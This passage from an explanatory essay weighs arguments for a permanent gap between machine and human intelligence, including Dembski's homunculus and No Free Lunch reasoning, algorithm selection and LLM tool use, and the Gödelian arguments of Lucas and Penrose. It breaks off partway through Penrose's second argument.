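# The case for and against a permanent gap between machine and human intelligence

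## What the claim of a permanent gap says

The permanent-gap thesis is the claim that no machine will ever match human general intelligence, however much hardware and software improve. René Descartes held a version of it in the seventeenth century, and philosophers, physicists and engineers have argued over it since the arrival of electronic computers. In *Artificial Intelligence’s Homunculus Problem*, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski describes what its defenders want to show. Two colleagues had asked him for a good argument that artificial intelligence (AI) can be no match for human intelligence. All three wanted a reason to think that "there will always remain a sharp discontinuity between machine and human intelligence".

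Dembski, best known as an advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show the marks of a designing mind), says he has no strict proof that machines cannot match human intelligence. He also accepts the sceptics' favourite reply, that people once called human flight and travel to the moon impossible. These were illusions of impossibility, mistaken beliefs that something achievable cannot be done. But he thinks that those who expect machines to match human intelligence are under an illusion of possibility, believing that something can be done because it is easy to imagine. His example is HAL 9000, the talking computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. Anyone can picture HAL, but "getting a real Hal is another matter".

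People have been confidently wrong about limits before, as they were about flight, and a machine like HAL is easy to imagine. Both would be true whether or not machines can match human intelligence, so neither label settles much by itself. The case for a permanent gap depends on Dembski's argument that AI only ever solves specific problems and lacks anything that could choose among its solutions as circumstances change.

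The essay is undated on Dembski's own site, but a note in *It Comes Naturally* (Salvo, Winter 2018) lists it as a May 30, 2018 post on a blog called "Freedom, Technology, Education". Dembski could then describe natural language processing and accurate translation as "duds for AI", but by early 2024 he was calling the new language models the biggest development in AI of his lifetime, in a podcast interview transcribed in Mind Matters' *Transcript Episode 281 Bill Dembski Episode 3* (2024).

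Dembski's conclusion still became firmer. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, the essay the podcast was about, he sees sound reasons to think human-level AI is "inherently unattainable" and expects it to remain science fiction forever. He compares it to ten staples of the genre, including faster-than-light travel, but admits that established physics is enough to dismiss those ten, while refuting human-level AI takes more than physics. He says the recent advances are each specific to a single domain and gives text generation as an example. But much human work consists of producing text, so that domain is broad.

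The thesis matters to people who fear a catastrophe from AI because their fear usually assumes that machines can equal or surpass us. Salvo's *AI Apprehension* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told a conference in 2017 that computers can in theory emulate and exceed human intelligence and that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization. If the gap is permanent, that assumption is false, and Dembski concludes that we have no reason to feel threatened, though whether safety follows from a gap is a separate question.

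### Algorithms, Turing machines and language models

Most of the arguments turn on what computers can do in general, so a few ideas from the theory of computation are needed.

An algorithm, which logicians call an "effective method", is a procedure that someone can follow by rote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an effective method, and so is the truth-table test in logic, which checks whether a formula is true regardless of which of its component statements are true or false.

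The truth-table test also shows the difference between *in principle* and *in practice*. A formula with *n* component statements needs a table of 2ⁿ rows. A hundred statements need about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would take some forty trillion years. No law or theorem rules out the calculation, but nobody will ever finish it. But cleverer methods settle many such formulas quickly, so a practical barrier may come from one method rather than from the problem itself.

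In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the human clerk with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the scanner determine what the machine writes or erases, how it moves along the tape, and whether it changes state. To add one to a binary number, for instance, the scanner starts at the rightmost digit. As long as it finds a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. When it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. Almost every modern computer is logically a universal machine with limited memory.

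The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim from a different mathematical definition. Logicians commonly accept the thesis on strong evidence rather than proof, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. The philosopher Saul Kripke, however, has argued that a proof is possible.

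The thesis covers only what a clerk with a pencil can work out by following rules. It leaves open whether everything a brain does amounts to following rules, so it does not establish that a computer can do whatever a mind can. To argue for that, people appeal to a much stronger principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith are among the firmest defenders of a permanent gap. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they correctly object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem.

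Computation theory also has impossibility proofs, and one of them refuted an expectation that Dembski would call an illusion of possibility. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that a systematic, computational treatment of logical formulas was to be expected. Eight years later Church and Turing each showed, relying on what is now called the Church-Turing thesis, that no algorithm can decide for every formula of standard first-order logic whether it is provable. Hilbert and Ackermann dropped the sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

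A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the values to reduce the average error. Developers often train the model further to reason and use tools. The finished model is an algorithm because it is arithmetic on a digital computer, even though nobody writes down the rules by which it answers a question. Any limit on all algorithms therefore applies to LLMs, though a limit on LLMs need not apply to programs of other designs.

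Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. Dembski defines it slightly more strongly, as a machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability.

### Several claims under one name

People who deny that machines will catch up with us are often denying different things.

Some proponents of a permanent gap predict a performance gap, a difference in what machines and people can do. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, hold that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because people cope with open-ended situations that no obtainable mathematical model captures. Others assert an understanding gap, a difference in meaning, thought or experience that could remain even if performance were equal. The standard example is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself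 in a locked room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle grants the machine a perfect performance but denies that it understands anything.

This difference is easy to miss because "strong AI" has two meanings, so two people can both reject it and agree about very little. Dembski calls himself a sceptic of "strong AI", by which he means the view that machines will catch up with people and then exceed them. Searle also attacks "strong AI", but he means the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind.

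They may also have different machines in mind. The narrowest claims concern LLMs. Mind Matters (2024) reports Dembski's view that today's most advanced systems need outside information "to keep them from collapsing", so LLMs depend on people to keep supplying them with something new. Even if he is right about systems that depend on human text, that would tell us little about a machine that collected its own information through cameras and experiments.

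A wider claim covers every digital computer. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) suggests that the laws of physics may allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, and that conscious thought may depend on them. The limit would apply to computers but not to a device that used the same physics. Searle similarly thinks that an artificial machine could think if it had the causal powers of a brain. He denies only that running a program could ever be enough.

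The broadest version of the claim allows no exceptions. In an essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2024), the author argues that "no machine is or ever will be" intelligent, and that those who disagree have misunderstood what kind of thing human intelligence is, rather than its degree.

The word "never" can mean impossible in principle or impossible in practice. Penrose's barrier would be one of principle. If thought involves non-computable physics, no computer, however fast, could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim about practice, though a permanent one. They call AGI mathematically impossible, which sounds like a claim of principle, but they also write that a complex system might be perfectly computable if somebody had the right equations and starting conditions, which they deny anybody can get.

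William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, pressed this point against their book. He argues that they show only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, that they do not rule out theories of another kind, and that a perfect model of the human brain may not be needed anyway. In a draft for a debate book, *Will AI Succeed?*, he argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the classic results of computation theory. This is a strong reply to claims that the gap is permanent in principle. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that the gap is permanent in practice, since something can be computable and still forever out of reach, like the hundred-statement truth table.

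So much of the evidence doesn't bear on the version of the claim it is used against. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the late 1990s, it refuted the view that machines could not play chess at that level. It did not refute Dembski, who grants in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the champion programs at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* are impressive, but denies that they prove anything about AGI. An actual AGI would refute Landgrebe and Smith's thesis, but Searle could still make the same argument he made in 1980. If engineers ran a complete and accurate simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer, Penrose would be wrong about the physics, but Searle would answer that the simulation need not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet.

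No number of machine failures can prove that the gap is permanent, though a single success could refute the claim. Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their paper on faults in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare AI systems, but they concede that these faults do not prove their thesis. The thesis covers all machines at all times, whereas a faulty benchmark can be repaired. Its defenders therefore need a general argument about machines and cannot rely on the latest model's mistakes.

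### Who holds which position

The table also lists two critics, Rapaport and John McCarthy, a computer scientist who helped found AI research. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), McCarthy reviewed Penrose's second book on the subject and replied that he had no objection to new physics but did not think AI needed any.

| Who | Kind of gap | Which machines | Sense of "never" |
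|---|---|---|---|
| Dembski, 2018 | Performance | AI as programmers now build it | Unlikely ever; no strict proof |
| Dembski, later essay | Performance, and inner life as well | All computing machines | Inherently unattainable |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Performance | All computers | In practice, permanently: nobody can obtain the models |
| Penrose | Understanding, and performance that depends on it | All computers, but not every possible device | In principle |
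| Searle | Understanding | Anything that merely runs a program | In principle |
| Essayist for Oxford University Press | A difference in kind | All machines | Without exception |
| Rapaport | None shown | Computers | No accepted proof of a barrier |
| McCarthy | None | Computers | Present physics is enough |

People hold these positions with or without religious belief. Dembski thinks that treating AGI as a live possibility reduces people to machines, and he calls AGI an idol in the biblical sense. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists and treat the mind as entirely physical. Searle considers thought as biological as digestion, and he accuses believers in strong AI of being the real dualists because they suppose that a mind can be separated from the brain.

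## The argument that general intelligence needs a master algorithm

Dembski starts from the idea that every AI program, from the old rule-based expert systems to modern machine learning, solves some specific problem. He thinks every such problem amounts to searching a space of possibilities for a target, which the program has to reach efficiently and reliably. A chess program searches the available moves for a good one. A medical program searches a list of diseases for the one that fits the symptoms.

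Dembski then imagines a library that pairs every well-defined search with an algorithm that solves it well enough. He denies that this library would be intelligent, because nothing in it could select the right algorithm for a situation. A person who smells smoke during a chess game stops thinking about chess, and the library would need another part to make that kind of switch. Dembski calls the missing part a homunculus, after the little man that bad theories of perception place inside the head to observe what the senses send in. Those theories explain nothing, because the little man's own perception then needs explaining, perhaps by another little man inside him.

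Dembski's homunculus would be a master algorithm that takes in a situation and finds the right algorithm for it, a task he calls a "search for a search". He thinks that progress on ordinary searches brings it no closer, since a program can play perfect chess without being able to tell when to play chess. The homunculus can't be another library of algorithms with its own chooser, because that would restart the regress. A future machine might invent its methods as it goes instead of drawing on a library, but Dembski replies that nobody has any idea what such a program would look like. He also thinks mathematical results show that the search for a search has no general solution.

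The argument depends mostly on its mathematics. Without the mathematics, it shows only that nobody had built a master algorithm by 2018, which is a poor guide to what people will build later. The description of AI as search is also less restrictive than it sounds. Almost any task fits it, and even a well-defined search can cover much of what people do. For example, finding a helpful reply to whatever a person has just typed is a search through all possible texts.

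### Descartes's universal instrument

Dembski finds the same idea in the *Discourse on Method* (1637), where Descartes gave two ways to tell a lifelike machine from a human being. First, a machine might utter words, but it could never arrange them to answer the sense of whatever anyone said to it. Second, even if it did some things better than we do, it would fail at others, which would reveal that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. In Dembski's translation, intelligence is "a universal instrument that can meet all contingencies", while a machine needs a specific arrangement for every specific action, so Descartes thought no machine could contain enough arrangements for all the events of a life.

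Descartes was slightly more cautious than the two English translations that Dembski quotes suggest. He wrote that such a machine was *moralement impossible*, which in the French of his day meant impossible for all practical purposes, but both translations use only "impossible". Descartes was estimating how many mechanisms would fit into one body, and he knew only machines such as clocks and water-driven statues.

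Turing's universal machine refuted Descartes's estimate in 1936, at least for hardware, because it needs new instructions on its tape to perform a new action, but no new parts. Dembski's argument is the part of Descartes's that survives, because something must still supply the right instructions at the right moment.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Dembski's mathematical evidence begins with the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, by the mathematical statistician Häggström (2007), gives an unusually plain account of the basic theorem.

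A search algorithm evaluates a function at one point after another in a finite set, where each value comes from a finite list. It can use all earlier results to choose the next point, but it cannot evaluate the same point twice. It succeeds if, say, at least one of the values it finds is high enough. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over every possible function, the probability of success after a given number of evaluations is the same for all algorithms. On this average, a hill-climber, which always moves to the highest neighbouring point, does no better than an algorithm that picks points at random.

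For example, if each of three points in a row has the value 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The searcher wants to find a 1 and may look at two points.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Points 1 and 2 include a 1 | Points 2 and 3 include a 1 | Values never fall from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
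| 1, 0, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

Each strategy finds a 1 six times out of eight. So does looking at points 1 and 3, as does any strategy that picks the second point after seeing the value at the first.

Now suppose the searcher knows that the values never fall from left to right, which leaves only four functions. Looking at points 2 and 3 finds a 1 in three of the four, while looking at points 1 and 2 finds one in only two. The two searches are no longer equally good, because the structure of the problem favours starting from the right-hand end.

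Häggström explains the tie by noting that averaging over all possible functions is the same as setting the value at each point by an independent roll of a fair die. The values already seen then give no information about the rest, so even a clever algorithm has nothing to learn.

Even there, blind search can find good answers. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog critical of intelligent design, quotes Thomas English's calculation that 916 points picked at random will, with 99.99% certainty, include one better than 99% of all the points, whatever the size of the space. Blind search becomes useless when acceptable answers are extremely rare, as readable essays are among random strings of letters.

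### What it costs to find a good search

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks extended this reasoning to the search for a search, under the name "conservation of information". In Mind Matters News' *Bill Dembski*, a 2025 podcast interview apparently recorded in early 2024, Dembski explains it with an Easter egg hidden in an enormous field. Somebody guides the searcher to the egg by calling out "warmer" and "colder". But other directions would have led the searcher away from it, so the problem becomes finding the right directions among all the possible ones, which Dembski says is always at least as hard as searching the field.

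The mathematical version puts a bound on the chance of finding a good search blindly. Suppose that a blind search succeeds with probability *p*. If you pick your search blindly, the chance of picking one that succeeds with probability *q* or better is at most *p/q*. With *p* = 1/1000 and *q* = 1/10, that chance is at most 1/100.

The proof assumes that picking a search blindly and then running it is equivalent to a blind search, so it succeeds with the same overall probability *p*. Let *r* be the share of searches that succeed with probability *q* or better. These searches alone contribute at least *r* × *q* to the overall success rate, so *r* × *q* is at most *p*, and *r* is at most *p/q*. In the example, a 1/100 chance of picking a good search and a 1/10 chance that it then works multiply to 1/1000, the success rate of a blind search.

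The algebra is right, but its importance depends on which searches are available to choose from. *Fitness surfaces and searches* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015) points out that Dembski, Marks and their co-author Winston Ewert treat a search as a probability distribution over the points and do not require it to consider how good the points are. Their collection therefore includes procedures that ignore all evidence and procedures that head straight away from the target. AI engineers start with methods that respond to evidence, test them, and keep the ones that work, rather than choosing at random from such a collection.

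Dembski would answer that the engineers' knowledge also had to come from somewhere, which is true. This answer matters in the dispute for which he developed these ideas, over whether evolution could produce complex organisms without a designer. In that dispute, he hopes to find information that must have come from outside. In 2005, he sent a draft on the "No Free Lunch regress" to a list of critics that included Richard Dawkins and Wolpert, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005).

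It helps him much less against AI, because nobody expects an intelligent machine to get its information from nowhere. Its designers and training data supply some, and it can collect more. A summary of the interview, Mind Matters News' *Information, Evolution & AI*, allows for this by stating that a system that solves a complex problem must contain the necessary information or have access to it. Ewert has granted that physics also provides some information. In a passage that The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) reproduces, he agrees that distant things affect each other only weakly, that this should make the landscape that evolution searches somewhat smoother than chance would, and that the smoothness is a source of information.

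Wolpert had already objected to how Dembski used his theorems in *No Free Lunch* (2002), a book against Darwinian evolution. In a review that a forum member reposted as *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002), he called the book "written in jello", meaning that it was too imprecise to be judged right or wrong. Dembski had never specified the quantities that the theorems deal with. Dembski told other critics that he was not offering a strict mathematical proof, and that the theorems illustrated only one case of his wider point about information. Häggström judged the argument irrelevant to evolutionary biology.

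Both men were writing about evolution, but Wolpert's complaint also applies to the homunculus essay. Dembski never specifies which situations a master algorithm would face, how often each would come up, or how well the algorithm would have to do. Until someone specifies these, the theorems support no conclusion about such an algorithm.

Wolpert also remarked that the theorems seemed to fail where the searchers change the problem for one another, as competing species do. He and Macready later proved that in self-play, where a program improves by playing against itself, some algorithms are better than others even when averaged over all possible problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play.

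### Real problems resemble one another

The average in the No Free Lunch theorem gives every possible function the same weight, and almost all of those functions are noise. Real problems have structure. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a slightly altered recipe usually produces a similar dish. Häggström says that in almost every concrete problem we have at least a rough idea of how the values vary, and that no such theorem prevents a good algorithm from exploiting it.

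A learning method exploits structure through its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make it do well on some kinds of problem and badly on others. A convolutional neural network, for example, suits photographs because it detects small patterns among neighbouring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

A thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, shows how much built-in assumptions matter. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes it at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). Suppose that a surgeon cut the million or so nerve fibres leaving each of an infant's eyes and inserted a device that always shuffled the signals in the same way. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's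 wiring assumes that neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene. A convolutional network would have the same difficulty. A network that connected every pixel to every unit in the same way would learn the shuffled pictures as well as ordinary ones, but it would usually perform worse than a convolutional network on ordinary pictures.

Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed as often as they do because the laws of physics tend to produce unusually simple patterns, and deep networks are well suited to learning these. The patterns have symmetries and mostly local effects. If they are right, one set of preferences can work for a very wide range of problems.

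Dembski nearly admits this when he writes that the search for a search has no general solution and "must be adapted to specific circumstances", though he takes that as a point in his favour. But the physical world, with people in it, is also a specific circumstance. If a master algorithm were adapted to it, it wouldn't matter that the algorithm was useless in nearly all of the worlds over which Wolpert and Macready averaged.

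### Programs that choose programs

Dembski claimed in 2018 that AI practitioners had made no headway in getting a machine to find the right algorithm for a problem, but this was already wrong. The computer scientist John Rice had set out the task in 1976 as the "algorithm selection problem". You measure features of the problem, use them to predict how well each available algorithm will do, and run the most promising one.

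SATzilla, a program from the 2000s, worked in this way on logical formulas. Its task was to label each component statement true or false so that the whole formula came out true. No single solver is fastest on all formulas, so SATzilla's designers ran a set of solvers on many examples and fitted a model that predicts each solver's running time from features that are quick to measure, such as the number of statements and how they are connected. For a new formula, SATzilla computes these features and starts the solver with the shortest predicted time. It won several gold medals at the 2007 competition for such programs.

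SATzilla searches for a search, although only within a single subject and among solvers that people had collected. It also weakens Dembski's regress. Its chooser is much simpler than the solvers it chooses among, and it needs no chooser of its own because it always follows the same procedure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the general point in the 1970s that an inner agent does no harm in a theory of the mind as long as it is less capable than the whole mind it helps to explain.

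Meta-learning extends the idea from choosing methods to acquiring them. In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published a method that trains a network on many small tasks, adjusting its starting values until it can learn a new task from a few examples and a few steps of further training. The new task has to resemble the old ones, as Wolpert and Macready's work suggests.

LLMs made the library itself seem unnecessary. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that a single network, GPT-3, could translate, unscramble words or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its internal values. The network identifies the task from the text. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one set of internal values to play Atari games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm.

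Tool use comes even closer to Dembski's picture of an algorithm that directs other algorithms. To build Toolformer in 2023, researchers at Meta had a language model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other programs into ordinary text. They kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with those calls included. The trained model could call a calculator partway through a sentence about percentages without anyone telling it to. Developers now routinely build tool use into their main models.

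Dembski's 2024 essay takes little account of this work. He complains that AI programs are specific to their domains. He writes that chess programs don't play *Minecraft*, and that joining a chess program to a *Minecraft* program would bring nobody closer to a machine that can learn any game. He also objects that AlphaZero needs a game that a computer can represent neatly, with a clear measure of good and bad play. This objection is fair, because much of what people do has no such measure. He is less convincing about LLMs, because he confines them to the domain of language, which he himself calls a general instrument for expressing human intelligence. In the interview he reports that ChatGPT can solve almost all the problems that a physicist friend sets his undergraduates, and he recommends it as a tutor and for looking things up.

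He writes that a robot able to speak English, drive safely, learn new board games, play musical instruments and do plumbing and electrical work would "take us a long way toward AGI". This makes his position easier to test than it was in 2018, because people can check whether machines can do these things.

### Chess with two pieces swapped

As an example of a machine's inability to adapt, Dembski describes a version of chess in which knights move like bishops and bishops like knights. An ordinary chess program would be useless at this game, he says, because many of its moves would be illegal.

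The example is easier than he thought. If you call every knight a bishop and every bishop a knight, you have ordinary chess again, except that these pieces begin on each other's squares. That arrangement is one of the starting positions in Chess960, a variant that standard programs such as Stockfish play better than any human. Still, somebody has to notice that renaming the pieces solves the problem, and Dembski says machines can't notice this sort of thing.

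Programs have adapted to less convenient changes. Since 2005, researchers have held competitions in "general game playing", where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play it without human help. In 2020 a DeepMind team working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling. The same learning method worked for all nine, but AlphaZero had to train afresh for each, whereas a strong human player would keep much of what they knew.

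*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, describes a test of LLMs that is very close to Dembski's example. The researchers asked several models whether short sequences of opening moves were legal, first in ordinary chess and then with the knights and bishops on each other's starting squares. GPT-4 was far less accurate on the altered game. Accuracy also fell on other familiar tasks after a small change to the rules, such as doing arithmetic in an unusual base. Dembski could fairly cite these results as evidence that the models of that time relied partly on what they had often seen. But the results don't show a permanent limit, since GPT-4 is now an old model and human players also make more mistakes when the pieces are rearranged.

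### What the theorems imply about people

The No Free Lunch theorems apply to any procedure that picks its next guess from what it has seen so far, so if a brain works like that, they apply to brains as well as computers. The AI researcher François Chollet drew this conclusion in 2019, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He wrote that human intelligence is no better than any other method when averaged over every possible problem, and that people do well because they are adapted to a narrow range of problems.

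Yampolskiy also argues that people are not general intelligences. By his definition, a general agent can learn anything that another agent can learn, and people can't. They can't reliably multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or picture four-dimensional shapes. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a computer using one of the simplest rules of thumb. Yampolskiy reserves the term AGI for a machine that could learn anything learnable, a much higher standard than matching people. His evidence makes the ordinary standard of matching people easier to meet. Humans don't have Descartes's universal instrument either, so a machine could match us with a chooser as limited as ours, provided that it copes with the same problems.

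Yampolskiy claims too much when he adds that an AI agent could escape the theorems by choosing among many algorithms. An agent that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, and averaged over all possible functions, it performs no better than any other. Dembski is right at least that no master algorithm, human or artificial, is best for everything.

To get from this limit to a permanent gap, Dembski has to exempt people from it, which he does in the 2024 essay. He raises the objection that if machines need outside information to create anything new, humans must need it too, and he answers that humans do need it and receive it. He thinks that organisms show no sign of being mechanisms, that quantum physics leaves room for information from "transcendent sources", and that a creative person resembles a radio, which transmits a symphony without composing it. But showing that quantum physics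 allows such a signal would not show that one exists. Dembski also cites Einstein's and Poincaré's accounts of sudden inspiration, which unconscious thinking could explain equally well. A reader who already believes that minds receive information from beyond nature has a reason to expect a permanent gap, but that reason does not depend on the No Free Lunch theorems.

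## The argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Showing that people are exempt from the limits on algorithms, without appealing to anything beyond nature, would require finding a task that people can do and no algorithm can. Some philosophers and mathematicians think the logician Kurt Gödel found one in 1931, when he published two theorems about the limits of formal proof.

### The two theorems

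A formal system consists of axioms, which are assumed without proof, and rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer can check whether any supposed proof follows the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements.

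Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Anyone could then check by calculation whether the number *y* is the code of a proof of formula number *x*, much as they could check whether *y* is a multiple of *x*. He used this coding to build, for any suitable system F, a sentence G(F) meaning that no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F. G(F) therefore amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".

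Suppose F did prove G(F). Some number would then be the code of the proof, and F, which can do simple arithmetic, could verify this and so prove that G(F) is false, which would make F inconsistent. This gives the first theorem, that if F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove G(F). G(F) means that F cannot prove G(F), so if F is consistent, G(F) is true.

The usual way to express F's consistency in arithmetic is the sentence Con(F), "no number is the code of a proof in F that 0 = 1". The second theorem is that if F is consistent, it cannot prove Con(F).

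The dispute depends on how the theorems are connected. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that Peano arithmetic proves that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A machine can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning up to this point. A person who claims to see that G(F) is true is ahead of F only if they also know that F is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

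The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. His argument comes down to this:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that matched a human mind would be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic, because people are.
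3. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
5. Therefore no machine matches the human mind.

Lucas describes the dispute as a game. His opponent names a machine, and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence. The opponent can add that sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds the whole infinite series of such sentences by a fixed rule has a further Gödel sentence, so Lucas thinks the mind "always has the last word".

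The last word becomes harder to find as the game goes on. To continue after infinitely many additions, a player has to describe how far the series has gone. Feferman confirms that no algorithm can do this systematically for every stage the theory allows, but nobody has shown that people can always do it either.

Lucas admits that the question the machine cannot answer is "rather niggling, even trivial", and that machines may outdo us in nearly every other respect. He needs only one difference, because he wants to show that minds are not machines. But if the question is whether machines will match people at cognitive tasks, this gap would be very small. A machine's Gödel sentence also has to encode the machine's whole program, which for an LLM includes billions of numbers.

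### Do we know that we are consistent?

Turing had considered an argument of this kind in 1950. He replied that people also give wrong answers, and that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas has a good answer to the second point. Anyone who says that the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, so he only has to show a limitation in whichever one they name.

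Turing's remark about wrong answers is a stronger objection, because people who make mistakes may also contradict themselves, which would make premise 2 false. Gödel's theorem still applies to a consistent machine that asserts falsehoods, but it doesn't restrict an inconsistent one. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines.

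Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything. He added that a machine that corrected its own mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, but this is doubtful. In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied machines that can revise earlier answers. The statements left after all of such a machine's corrections need not be the theorems of any formal system, because there may be no way to list them without sometimes having to remove one. Premise 1 fails for such a machine, and the theorem as Lucas uses it does not apply.

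Putnam's better-known objection, from 1960, is to premise 4. A person can prove that if a given machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To prove more than the machine can, the person must know that the machine is consistent, and the program of a machine as complicated as a brain may be too intricate for anyone to tell.

Lucas thinks a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency, since we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all. But having to assume this is different from seeing that it is true. The history of logic gives some reason for caution. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

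The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas had shown at most that if we are machines, we cannot know which machines we are. That would limit our self-knowledge but wouldn't rule out our being machines, because something can be a machine without knowing its own program.

Lucas's game, taken literally, raises a further difficulty. If he answers every machine with its Gödel sentence, he will sometimes be wrong, because the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine is false. To answer only the consistent machines, he would have to identify them, which no algorithm can do in every case. Crediting him with this ability therefore assumes from the start that he is not a machine. The logician Stanisław Krajewski has argued that anyone who tries to outdo all machines in this way ends up inconsistent or unsound, and *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019)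 accepts his refutation.

Dembski believes in a permanent gap, but he rejects this argument for it. People find Gödel sentences for systems outside themselves, whose whole logical structure they can inspect, and Dembski points out that programmers can get computers to do the same. He denies that people could find their own Gödel sentences, since we cannot look inside our heads and read the algorithm. He adds that quantum interference would change the algorithm if we tried. This last claim is speculative, and he does not need it, because someone with a perfect printout of their own algorithm would still have to establish that it was consistent.

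### Penrose's version

Penrose knew most of these objections when he wrote *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first argument in the book concludes, more cautiously than Lucas's, that human mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts this conclusion but sees no threat to AI in it, because people might run on a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

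Penrose finds that hard to believe. He argues that if someone set out the algorithm as axioms and rules, we would surely recognise each of them as valid, because our reasoning would not rest on rules we consider dubious. Chalmers answers that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, which processes a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program itself, and nobody could judge their validity by inspection.

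In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) argues that natural selection could hardly have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to settle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and those questions made no difference to our remote ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational. But if a general capacity that evolved for other purposes can extend to advanced mathematics, it might just as well be a computational one, so the appeal to evolution favours neither side.

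The book's second argument is more original. It starts by supposing "I am F", which is short for "the formal system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an additional axiom.
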